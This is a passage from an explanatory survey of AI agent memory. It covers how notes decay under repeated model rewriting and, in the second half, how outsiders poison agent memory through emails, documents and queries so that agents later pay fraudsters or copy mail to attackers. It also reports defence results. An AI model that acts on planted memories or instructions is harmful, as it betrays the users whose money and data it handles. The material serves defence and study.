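Suppose the shop's agent has a good rule for courier claims, with the seven-day limit and links to the cases behind it. The agent handles another hundred claims, and after each one a model rewrites the rule to account for the new case. The rule could become more accurate as the evidence grows. But each rewrite could also drop the limit, and the next rewrite would start from that version.

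*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems that keep updating their notes like this. The notes usually helped at first, then became less useful, and sometimes made the agent perform worse than it had with no memory. (ACE and the checklist tests come from other researchers named Zhang.) Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes more encouraging experiments, in which agents took notes and revised them between sessions.

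### ARC-AGI Stream

With real tasks, it is hard to tell why a note went wrong, because nobody knows for certain which tasks call for the same method. Zhang and colleagues therefore built ARC-AGI Stream, a long series of artificial puzzles modelled on ARC-AGI, a well-known test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle gives the model ten examples of coloured grids before and after a change, and the model must write a Python function that makes the same change.

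A generator builds each puzzle from one of six families and one of seven skills. The family determines which shapes to change, such as the largest ones or those inside a frame, and the skill determines how to change them, such as by recolouring or mirroring. Because each puzzle's family, skill and solution are known, the researchers can check whether a lesson mixes puzzles that don't belong together.

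The agent has one store for solved puzzles and another for lessons. It can *retain* a puzzle with its solution, *delete* an entry, or *consolidate* several puzzles into a lesson. One lesson in the study is roughly this: if there are two input grids of the same size and the output is twice as wide, give all the shapes in the first grid a single colour, copy the second grid unchanged, and join them side by side. Without the "if" clause, the lesson would also apply to puzzles where joining the grids makes no sense.

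### Failing at puzzles it had already solved

GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without any memory. Zhang and colleagues then had it write lessons from the same 19 puzzles and their correct solutions, so it had no bad examples to learn from. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds. When it updated them after each puzzle, it solved only about 54% by the tenth round. (In the abstract, the researchers write that GPT-5.4 "fails on 54%" of the puzzles. In the body of the paper, 54% is the share it still solves, and a chart gives 52.6%, or 10 of 19.)

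The starting score of 100% may exaggerate the drop. A model that solves a puzzle only some of the time will tend to do worse when it retries the puzzles it happened to get right. Zhang and colleagues also ran the experiment ten times on a larger set of 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory, and the results suggest that luck does matter:

| Memory | Average solved per run | Solved at least once in ten runs |
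|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one pass | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved all 33 at least once, but only 58.5% of them in a typical run. If the researchers chose the 33 because GPT-5.4 had solved them in those same runs, the top row overstates how well the agent does without memory. The clearest evidence is therefore the fall from 55.1% on the first pass to 38.5% on the tenth, since the agent used lessons both times. Scores varied by about 5 points from run to run, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop of nearly 17 points.

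Other tasks showed a similar pattern. On ScienceWorld, the simulated science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 updates, then declined until the test ended after 100 updates. On WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent using Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) succeeded 64% of the time when its workflows came from 8 examples. With 128 examples, its success rate fell to 20%, the same as with no memory.

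Starting with good notes didn't prevent the decline either. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write notes for household tasks, then had the much smaller GPT-5-nano keep updating them. Three models did worse with the notes as the updates accumulated. This is a reason not to leave maintenance to a small model, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 would have made its own notes worse.

### Which part of an update does the damage?

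An update can lose information when the model first turns a case into a lesson. Existing lessons can also influence how the model interprets the next case. And if the model edits old entries, it can damage lessons that were correct. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and changed only what it could see or do during an update:

| What the update may do | Puzzles solved |
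|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons (the default) | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw trajectories, with no lessons | 76.6% |

They conclude that editing old lessons does the most damage, but the table shows that letting the model see them does about as much. The default presumably allows both editing and deletion, so the third row differs from it only in banning edits, and that ban raised the score by 20.8 points. When the model could only add lessons, hiding the old ones raised the score by 20.0 points. Even then, the agent scored 6.6 points lower than with the raw trajectories, presumably because the model lost some information when it first wrote each lesson.

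Deleting entries helped, which fits a case from WebShop. One saved workflow kept sending the agent to the next page of products when it should have clicked "Buy Now". The agent's success rate rose when the researchers removed that workflow.

Small losses add up quickly when each rewrite works only from the previous version. If a detail has probability *p* of surviving one rewrite, and each rewrite is independent, its chance of surviving *n* of them is

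$$P(\text{detail survives}) = p^n$$

With *p* = 0.95, the courier's seven-day limit has a 60% chance of surviving ten rewrites and an 8% chance of surviving fifty. But if the model rereads the original cases each time, it can put back a limit that an earlier version left out. This simplified calculation is not a result from the study, but it may explain why GPT-5.4 could write lessons from all 19 puzzles 50 times without harm.

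In the same study, padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points, so the length of the notes alone can't explain the decline. Using GEPA to improve the agent's prompt recovered only part of the loss, and the resulting prompt told the agent to distrust its memory.

### How lessons go wrong

When the model had to consolidate eight new puzzles at every step, it often merged puzzles from different families into one lesson, though it could tell the families apart if it had time. When it could keep raw puzzles instead, it needed 71 steps and 568 puzzles to collect examples from all six families. In the shop, an agent forced to write a lesson every evening might combine a claim against the courier with one against a supplier and produce a deadline that applies to neither.

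A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies. In some of the household tasks, the agent has to put an object somewhere, and in others it has to clean the object first. Lessons from one kind of task became so general that they misled the agent on the other. On a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, agents that kept adding to a single memory scored 203 points lower than agents that started a new one for each task (presumably in total, or about 14 points per task). Overgeneral lessons built up about five times as fast in the single memory as in the separate ones, and useless lessons about twenty times as fast, according to a model that rated the entries.

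The opposite can happen when recent cases are too similar. After Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave the model puzzles from a single family, it could still solve exact copies of them but failed on simple variations. If every parcel damaged in one week contained a teapot, the shop's agent might conclude that a claim needs a photo of the lid and spout, which wouldn't help with a claim for a broken frying pan.

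These failures need different fixes. Better grouping would keep the supplier's deadline out of the courier's rule, but it wouldn't restore a missing seven-day limit or make a week of teapots more varied.

### Does it help to let the agent decide?

Some of the damage may come from requiring a lesson after every step. On ARC-AGI Stream, Zhang and colleagues compared agents that had to consolidate in every round, and couldn't keep any raw puzzles between rounds, with agents that could choose. Over 400 steps, the agents with a choice generally solved more puzzles and, according to the abstract, were twice as accurate. They quickly filled the space for raw puzzles and wrote few lessons.

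The few lessons they wrote helped little. Agents that could keep and delete puzzles but not write lessons did at least as well, and agents that used only the lessons did no better than agents without memory. Part of the problem may be the change from code to prose. In a related test, the model solved 86% of puzzles when earlier solutions were in its context as code, but 66% when they were described in words.

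Freedom was less helpful in a test with newer models. Each one ran in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, with the largest reasoning budget available. It could read, revise and delete its notes as it liked:

| Model | No memory | Highest score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

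All four models improved and then declined. Zhang and colleagues write that every model ended at or below its no-memory score, but Claude Sonnet 5 was still 8 points above its own. Measuring the decline from the highest score also makes it look larger, because the peak is partly luck. If this test used 50 puzzles, as others in the study did, GPT-5.5's rise from 78% to 80% was one more puzzle solved, and its fall to 68% was six fewer.

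Even allowing for chance, these results count against the idea that a better model solves the problem, and they complicate the case for letting the agent choose. The results may differ from the earlier test because the agents there had a separate place for raw puzzles, whereas the OpenCode agents could rewrite anything, including notes they should have left alone.

The researchers also tested seven published memory systems, including Mem0, Letta, ACE and AWM, with two models on three sets of tasks. Every system's performance fell from its peak in at least one of the six combinations of model and task set. That shows the problem is widespread, but the criterion is easy to meet, since a system with no lasting decline could also dip in one combination by chance.

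### Anthropic's notes, wiki and dreaming

Anthropic's experiments cover note-taking during work as well as the offline consolidation it calls dreaming. Anthropic ran them itself, on its own models.

In one test, Claude answered a series of questions by querying a database. 박정환 (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, explains that every question started a new session, so the agent kept nothing except a folder of notes. After each answer it received the correct one and could update the folder. The figures below are average scores:

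| Model | With notes | No memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 0.838 | 0.655 | 0.183 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.833 | 0.644 | 0.189 |
| Opus 5 | about 0.82 | 0.564 | about 0.26 |

IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* gives the same figures for the two newer models. The gains are large, and with notes Opus 5 nearly caught up with its successor. 杨's (2026) *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* reports that the older Sonnet 4.6 saved guesses it hadn't checked, while Opus 5 saved rules it had tested, along with earlier answers and warnings about traps. Telling models to record only their failures reduced the benefit. The shop's agent rarely receives correct answers to learn from.

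A second experiment used the video game Pokémon Red, in which players earn badges by beating gym leaders. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files and earned one badge. Claude Fable 5 had ten files (nine, according to 杨) and four badges. Qubit reports that Sonnet 3.7 opened separate files for battles, items and characters, and once spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move in the game. Fable 5 mostly wrote down strategies and rules, which it couldn't see on the screen.

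Fable 5 is a much newer and more capable model, so it would probably have earned more badges with any filing system, and its result doesn't show that fewer notes are better. Thomas also points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that Anthropic compared one run of each model. A fairer test would have one model play many times with each set of notes.

The clearest example of dreaming also comes from Pokémon. Claude had to cross a cave called Mt. Moon from west to east. It used a building near the western entrance as a landmark but wrote down that the building was on the eastern side, so whenever it left the building, it thought it had already crossed. According to Qubit, Claude fell from the same ledge three times, then walked back to the previous town and never reached the next one. Anthropic then ran dreaming on the same notes. The model compared them with the word-for-word log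 and corrected the mistake. With the corrected note, Claude reached the next town in just under 2,000 steps.

The case shows that dreaming can repair a false note, but a single pair of runs is too few to estimate how often it does so or how often it damages a correct one.

Anthropic's largest experiment had Claude Opus 5 build a wiki, a set of linked pages, from about 350,000 internal documents belonging to Stainless, a software company it had bought. Agents wrote, corrected and extended the wiki over 128 successive sessions. Anthropic then tested a model on 25 questions, each with several criteria for a good answer:

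| What the model could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| The wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| The wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the documents | 53% |
| The final wiki and search | 61% |

(IT之家 reports 54% for search alone.) The wiki kept getting more useful, but after 128 sessions it still did slightly worse on its own than ordinary search. Using both was best, although an 8-point lead on 25 questions could easily shrink in a larger test.

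It also saved about 20,000 tokens per question. The documents contain about 420 million tokens, so if the agents read each one just once, the wiki would have to help with 21,000 questions to save as many tokens as the agents used to read them. A company might recover the cost more quickly if it ran dreaming on a cheaper model, or if better answers were worth paying for.

The wiki seems most useful when an answer draws on several documents. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) reports that Claude scored 87% with its wiki and 73% with direct search on such questions about company mergers. 박정환 mentions another task where the wiki gave no clear gain because finding a single document was usually enough.

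### Do the results conflict?

The database test showed that notes help, which is compatible with most of what Zhang and colleagues found, since their agents also improved before they declined. An average over a whole run can hide a decline near the end. A hypothetical agent that scores 0.90 on its first 80 questions and 0.60 on the next 20 averages 0.84, well above Opus 5.5's no-memory score, even though its notes have become harmful. To check for such a decline, Anthropic would need to compare the agent's latest scores, not its running average, with those of an agent without notes.

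The corrected map note fits the study by Zhang and colleagues even better, because dreaming repaired the note by checking it against the original log. When the researchers forced agents to consolidate, the agents kept no raw puzzles from one round to the next, so a model that wrote a false lesson had nothing to check it against later. The researchers recommend keeping the originals for this reason.

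The number of cases a model reads at once also matters. On the household tasks, agents scored 17 to 38 points lower with notes that a model had updated in batches than with notes written from all the trajectories together. Dreaming is closer to the second, safer method, because it can read up to 100 sessions in one run and, as The Decoder reports, leaves the old store intact. But a team that ran dreaming every week, starting from the previous week's notes, would still be updating its notes repeatedly in larger batches.

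The wiki is the best evidence that repeated updates can help, since it improved over 128 sessions. However, a wiki about a fixed collection of documents gets better simply by covering more of them. Experience is messier because cases contradict one another and the world changes. The reported results also don't show what would happen if agents kept rewriting the wiki after it covered everything important.

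The consolidator trained by Ye and colleagues is also encouraging, because agents did better with its notes than with no memory, even after it had rewritten them repeatedly. It avoids several of the problems above because it waits for several sessions before consolidating and can reread the full trajectories. But it reads old notes while writing their replacements, so it could still carry a mistake forward. Training may have helped it avoid that, particularly on the ScienceWorld tasks it trained on.

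These results suggest that rewriting is riskiest when a model must do it after every case and can see only the last version of its notes. This is an inference from several studies that used different models and tasks. A direct test would run dreaming on one agent every week for a year and compare versions that could and couldn't read the original logs.

Good notes help only if the agent sees them. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes a test called Continual-ARC, in which the agent meets some puzzles more than once. One system had saved a rule for every recurring puzzle but showed the agent only six memory entries at a time, and the right rule was among them on 40 of 154 occasions. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by putting all the notes in the context window, so a failed search can't explain the decline they found.

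### Can raw episodes replace consolidation?

If rewriting is risky, the shop could stop consolidating and let the agent read old cases instead. Zhang and colleagues argue that any system that turns experience into lessons should have to beat the experience itself. Few of the systems they tested did so consistently. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

| Tasks and model | No memory | All logs | ACE | AWM | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
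|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini | 54 | 90 | 79 | 65 | 58 |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 73 | 81 | 81 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4 mini | 52 | 59 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 74 | 68 | 64 |

The logs have a large lead on ALFWorld's household tasks. On AppWorld the results are closer, and ACE does best with Claude Haiku 4.5. ACE beat every version of the logs in two of the seven combinations of model and tasks, in one case with the help of correct answers. The comparison favored the logs because the researchers tried six versions of them, such as using only some of the cases or letting a model choose which to keep, and compared each method with the best version.

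The "raw" logs in this comparison actually contained a summary of each attempt. Unlike the lessons, these summaries never combined attempts. So the results support keeping cases separate, but they don't show that an agent needs a full record of each one.

Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, goes further and proposes an event log that nothing can alter, which the agent searches with database queries. Any summaries would be separate views built from the log, so the agent could discard a bad one and write it again. Kumar reports that this design matched or beat specialised memory systems on the major benchmarks, and that dreaming did not improve it with strong models. His results come from outside both groups, but he published them for Hatchery, a vendor in this field, so they need the same independent checks as the claims of Mem0 and Zep.

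Keeping everything also causes problems. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 after facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. Zhang and colleagues accept that raw records aren't enough, because a log grows without limit and individual cases are hard to combine into a method for a new kind of problem.

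A shop might want a rule as well as a log because the courier's deadline can change. Suppose the courier extends it from seven days to ten. The log will still contain refused claims that were filed after eight or nine days, and an agent that reads only those cases won't file similar claims that the courier would now pay. With a line such as "The limit has been ten days since 1 June", the agent can interpret all the old refusals correctly. When the limit changes again, the agent should write a new line from the courier's notice and leave the old cases as they are.

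## How can outsiders plant false memories, and which defences work?

The kitchenware shop's agent reads email from anyone who writes to it and saves whatever seems useful. Suppose that in July a fraudster poses as the shop's frying-pan supplier and claims to have a new bank account. The agent saves the account number. In August the owner asks the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice, and it sends the money to the fraudster, whose only access was the shop's email address.

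This is called memory poisoning. It resembles prompt injection, in which an outsider hides an instruction in text that a model will read. An injected instruction normally works only while it is in the context window, so its effect ends with the session. But a poisoned memory needs only one successful write, as Dash, Ge and colleagues point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026). By August the fraudster's email was no longer in the context window, and the owner's request was ordinary.

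The attack succeeds only if the agent saves the false content, later retrieves it and then acts on it:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{saved}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{saved}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

A defence can reduce any of the three terms. Studies differ in which terms they measure and how much access the attacker has.

### How much access does an attacker need?

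*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes MINJA, an attack that plants records in an agent's memory through ordinary queries. Some early work assumed that the attacker could edit the memory store directly. MINJA's reported success rates were over 95% for planting a record and over 70% for the attack as a whole. The attack is dangerous when many users share one memory store, because a record planted by one user can affect another.

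*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) questions whether such rates would hold under realistic conditions. It studies agents that look up health records, where a successful attack could bring up the wrong patient's file and lead to a wrong prescription. In a busy clinic or shop, a false record would have to compete with thousands of genuine ones for a place in the search results.

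Other attackers plant false memories without using the agent themselves. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested office assistants that read their users' email and calendar invitations, which anyone can send. They tried 16 scenarios on five memory systems, including A-MEM, Mem0 and Letta, with four models. The agents saved the false content about 98% of the time, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time. But each memory store held only one simulated working week, so there were few other records the agents could retrieve instead of the false ones.

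ExpeL, a system that stores past attempts at tasks, had the lowest rate, 28%. Torres and colleagues think its agents treated the false content as an example to consider rather than a fact. But ExpeL followed ordinary prompt injections 92% of the time, while most of the other systems almost always ignored them.

Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, in 3,240 tests where the attacker could only place text in something the agent would read, such as a web page or a file. OpenClaw saved the false content in 34% of tests and HERMES in 67%. Saved content influenced a later session 17% of the time with OpenClaw and 65% with HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall attack success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

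Both agents ran on the same model, so the difference comes from the software around it. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its saved memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. Designers face a trade-off, because loading a file at every start is also the best way to keep an important instruction in the agent's context. The shop could limit the risk by letting only staff write to the files that always load.

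### Is saving a false memory the same as acting on it?

Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, measured the two separately in 29 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In a simulated office, the agent read a planted document that told it to copy outgoing email to an outside address. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked it to draft a status report. Three models never emailed the attacker, even though they had usually saved the address. Leong then ran a follow-up in which the user supplied the content of the report and asked the agent to send it:

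| Model | Saved the attacker's address (first test) | Emailed the attacker when asked for a draft | Emailed the attacker when asked to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |

The first test doesn't show that the last three models are safe, because they sent almost no email and so had hardly any opportunity to copy the attacker in. The follow-up changed both the content and the request to send, so we can't tell which made the difference.

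Counting saved memories can also overstate an attack's success. GPT-5.6 Luna used its save tool in all ten runs but never saved the attacker's address. Claude Opus 4.8 saved the address in four of ten runs, each time as part of a security warning. The wording of the saved record also mattered in the follow-up. GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku 4.5 emailed the attacker in 11 of the 17 runs where they had saved a plain instruction to forward email. They never did so in the other 23 runs, where they had saved a warning, a request to verify the address, or nothing about it.

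A shop testing its own agent should therefore read what the agent saves, then give it a task in which the false memory could do harm, such as paying an invoice in a test account.

### Have attackers used this outside laboratories?

There is much less evidence about real attacks. Cisco found and disclosed a memory-poisoning flaw in Claude Code, which Anthropic has since fixed. Disclosed flaws like this one show that an attack is possible, but not that criminals have used it. Dash and colleagues mention incidents involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, among others, but don't say how many people these affected.

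The clearest evidence that these attacks are used outside the laboratory comes from Microsoft, which has reported that companies seed the memories of AI assistants with recommendations for themselves. If a pan manufacturer did this to the shop's agent, customers would get biased advice, and nobody might notice because no money would go missing. The laboratory results can't show how common such attempts are, since they measure only how often an attack works when tried.

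### How consolidation removes the warning

An agent that remembers where a claim came from can treat it with suspicion, but consolidation can destroy that information. For example, the shop's log might contain "Email from an unknown sender: the supplier has a new bank account". After a model tidies the notes, the entry might be "Supplier's bank account", followed by the fraudster's number.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built A-MEM, call this provenance laundering in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*. In their tests, a model condensed material from web pages, emails and other outside sources into memories, which an agent used in a later task. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories, 93% of attacks succeeded on a set of invented cases. On cases based on an existing security test, agents carried out the attacker's action less often, but at least 96%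 of the memories presented outside content as the user's own history or as an established procedure. The prompt asked for helpful memories but didn't tell the model to keep track of sources, so a better prompt might lower these rates.

Consolidation can also remove doubt. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave Mem0 and LangMem, another memory product, a casual remark that someone had been promoted. Both stored it as fact in every test, whereas a store that kept the original words never did. An agent then used the memory to decide whether to grant that person access to restricted material. When the memory stated the promotion as fact, all five models tested granted every request that the false promotion would have justified. When the memory included "probably", two models granted none of these requests and the other three granted far fewer. Naming the source made much less difference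 than the wording did.

These results seem to favour keeping raw records, but Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *MemPoison* that stores of intact text were the easiest to poison and stores of extracted facts were more resistant. They think extraction breaks up and dilutes the harmful content. Both findings can be true, since rewriting may weaken an attacker's instruction while making an attacker's lie sound more certain. Keeping the original text as evidence is still sensible, but the agent shouldn't treat everything in it as advice.

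An ordinary programming mistake can also remove labels. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a system whose consolidation step rebuilt each merged entry from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the number of cases supporting the entry and a label that another team relied on. The developers added an automatic test to catch such losses. The program now also reports the total support before and after each run, and keeps word for word any lesson that the model failed to cover.

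When a model merges several sources into one entry, the program has to decide how far to trust the result. Xu and colleagues propose that a claim should have no more authority than its least trusted source:

$$\text{authority}(\text{claim}) \le \min_i\, \text{authority}(\text{source}_i)$$

A claim can gain authority only through a separate event that the software records, such as the user confirming it. The rule applies to each claim within an entry, so an unreliable account number doesn't reduce the authority of the supplier's correct phone number beside it. But the rule is so cautious that a fact staff had already entered loses authority if the program lists a stranger's email as further support for it.

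### Can a skill carry the same risk?

An agent that writes its own skills can turn a poisoned task into a procedure. In the tests by Dash and colleagues, HERMES saved a skill containing the attacker's step 58% of the time. In 62% of those cases, the step affected a later session. HERMES saves new skills without checking their content or asking for approval. It also revises them after use and treats any step that ran without an error as sound, so later versions may come to depend on the harmful step. (OpenClaw doesn't write skills in this way, so the researchers couldn't compare the two.)

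Sharing makes the source even harder to trace. If the shop copied a poisoned returns skill to a sister shop, the second agent would receive the harmful step without the log of the task that produced it. Staff there would see only instructions from a shop they trust. These figures come from skills that an agent wrote for itself in a laboratory, so they don't show how common malicious skills are among those that people download.

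### Can filters catch false memories?

Scanning incoming text for attacks can miss false memories that look like ordinary information. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to look for injected instructions, was the best of four detectors Dash and colleagues tried. It caught 84% of attacks with recognisable warning signs and 43% of those that resembled normal content, with false alarms on 1% of harmless texts. Another detector flagged 53% of harmless texts, which would make it useless for a shop. Retraining two of the detectors on memory poisoning helped only modestly.

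Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap when they ran PromptArmor with ChatGPT. It detected 85% of their attacks when phrased as commands, but 6% when the same attacks were phrased as polite requests or false statements. A stronger model may do better. In a separate test by Leong, three leading models each recognised a malicious document all 50 times it was presented and raised no false alarms on ten harmless ones. However, the test used only one malicious document, so it doesn't show how well the models would recognise other attacks.

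A filter must also check the input that carries the attack. In Leong's main experiment, the attack bypassed filters that checked the user's messages, because it arrived in a document that the agent fetched itself.

Checking each proposed memory before saving it works better, as long as the harm is contained in one record. Gao and colleagues tested 1,227 cases on ten models. In some cases, a single entry was false. In others, several entries were harmless separately but misleading together, or an entry lay dormant until a particular kind of task came up. The table shows how often the agent answered harmless tasks correctly and how often each kind of poisoning succeeded:

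| Defence | Harmless tasks correct | Single entry | Combined entries | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before saving | 93.7% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Ranking search results by the reliability of their source | 94.0% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Both, plus a filter for unusual entries | 93.8% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |
| Rejecting text that a language model finds improbable | 61.3% | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% |

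A check that looks at one record at a time can't easily recognise harm that depends on other records or on a future task. Ranking by source was the best single defence against attacks that combine several entries, probably because these attacks work only if the search returns all the entries together. Using several defences lowered scores on harmless tasks by less than one point, which is a worthwhile trade. But about one in seven dormant attacks still worked, which is too many for an agent that can make payments.

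### Checks at retrieval

Torres and colleagues checked memories before saving them and again at retrieval. In their strictest saving policy, a model scores each proposed memory on seven points, such as who supplied it, whether it contradicts other records and whether it contains instructions. Fixed rules turn the scores into a decision, and a second model checks for signs that the first was deceived. With three of the four models tested, this policy reduced the share of false memories saved to about 15%. The fourth model, the small Llama 3.1 8B, applied the checklist poorly and saved 77% of them.

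The retrieval check drops records that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information or come from an untrusted source with claims nobody can verify. With both checks, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded from start to finish, or 20% with Llama. In the detailed results for A-MEM, the score for matching the correct answers fell by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the models other than Llama. But the attackers knew nothing about the defence, and attackers who knew what it checks for might succeed more often. Torres and colleagues also chose its weights and thresholds by intuition.

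The retrieval check also treats memories as information, not commands, so it removes instructions from untrusted sources. This wouldn't stop the fraudster's account number, because that is a false fact, not an instruction. The shop needs some instructions in memory, including its returns procedure, so the program has to identify which ones staff wrote.

A simpler approach is to tell the model not to follow instructions found in memory. In one of Leong's experiments, GPT-5.1 followed this rule in all 50 runs and GPT-4.1 mini in none of its 50. A more dependable defence used software to remove unfamiliar email addresses and forwarding instructions from each record before the model read it. This cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0% with three models, though Leong warns that a disguised address could get through.

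Blocking access to memory altogether can fail too. When Leong removed the tool for recalling saved facts, GPT-5.1 still emailed the attacker in 74 of 99 runs, because it searched the shared documents and found the original malicious document. Removing the document search tool as well stopped every attack, but an agent without memory or documents isn't much use for office work.

### Limiting what an untrusted memory can justify

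Instead of trying to recognise every lie, the shop can limit the damage that one can do. Xu and colleagues have ordinary software check each action before it happens. It finds the memories behind the details of the action, such as the account to be paid, and compares their source with the risk. For the shop, their rules would work roughly like this:

| Action | Minimum source needed |
|---|---|
| Looking up an order | An outside email or web page |
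| Moving to another page on a website | The user's own history |
| Sending an email, paying an invoice or changing a password | Something the user has confirmed |

The agent could still use the fraudster's email to answer a question about recent messages from suppliers, but it couldn't pay the new account until the owner confirmed the payment. Her confirmation of a different payment wouldn't count, and neither would the words "confirmed by the owner" in a memory, because the software looks for confirmation only in its own records.

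In the tests, this check blocked every unauthorised high-risk action and allowed actions that the user had confirmed. That result follows largely from the design, since Xu and colleagues assumed that the software had recorded every source, confirmation and risk level correctly. The tests for usefulness covered actions that already had a confirmation on record, so they don't show how often the shop's owner would have to stop and approve something, or whether she would start approving requests without reading them.

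Labels that leave the decision to the model are much weaker defences. When Kwon marked the false promotion as unverified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still granted 52% of requests, down from 72%. Telling the models to distrust the memory stopped the mistakes, but only because they referred every request to a human, even when the memory was correct. When an agent could also check a reliable staff directory, all three models tested made every decision correctly. The shop's equivalent is to ring the supplier on a number it already had, because a second source supplied by the fraudster would be no help.

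Dash and colleagues suggest quarantine, which would hold back or demote records from untrusted sources, but they haven't measured how well it works. It would suit the account number, since the agent could keep the email as evidence but leave the number out of searches until someone had phoned the supplier. However, a supplier that really had changed banks would have to wait for its money.

### Should each user have a separate memory?

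Giving each user a separate store blocks MINJA's most direct route. But MINJA's developers point out that an attacker can get around this by impersonating another user, and that several attackers working together can avoid limits on how often each person can use the agent. Letting old memories fade doesn't help much, since an attacker can plant a record just before the victim uses the agent. Separate stores also don't stop the fraudster's email, because it arrives in the shop's own inbox.

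If the shop kept each customer's memories completely separate, it would lose some of its most useful knowledge. The agent knew to refund the April customer for her cracked casserole dish only because of another customer's case in March. A reasonable compromise is to store each customer's address, preferences and claims separately, and to share a general lesson only after staff have checked it against several independent orders.

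## What can go wrong without an attacker, and can it be undone?

Honest customers can teach the shop's agent bad habits too. Suppose the shop asks customers to rate each conversation. The agent refunds a man whose complaint has no merit, he rates the conversation five stars, and the agent saves the case as a success. The next customer with a weak complaint then gets a refund as well, even though nobody has lied to the agent and every record is accurate.

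### Repeating old answers

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how closely agents copy their past cases. They tested one agent that writes code to answer questions about health records, one that plans a car's path, and one that identifies attacks on a network. When a new task closely resembled the task in a retrieved record, the agent's output usually resembled the recorded output too. They call this experience-following. Most of the tests used GPT-4o mini, but they also found it with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

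Experience-following is useful when the record is right. When it is wrong, the agent repeats the error and may save its own wrong answer as another record, which makes the error easier to retrieve next time. The table shows how often each agent succeeded under different rules for saving cases:

| What the agent saved | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting records | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
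| Every case | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Cases that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Cases that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving every case was worse than saving none, although the difference on network attacks was negligible. The last row is a best case, because few agents have correct answers to check against. On the driving task, even when a language model filtered the cases, the agent did worse than with its starting records alone. Ouyang and colleagues had found that an unreliable judge did little harm, but their system saved general advice, whereas these agents had whole answers to copy.

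To check that bad records were the cause, Xiong and colleagues replaced the retrieved driving plans with correct ones. The agent improved immediately. When it saved everything or relied on the language model's filter, its lead over the version with uncorrected records kept growing.

They also tried deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor results. When correct answers guided the deletions, accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When the language model guided them, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the model sometimes deleted good records. A shop that relied on customer ratings might delete the records of cases where the agent had rightly refused a refund.

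### When experience weakens caution

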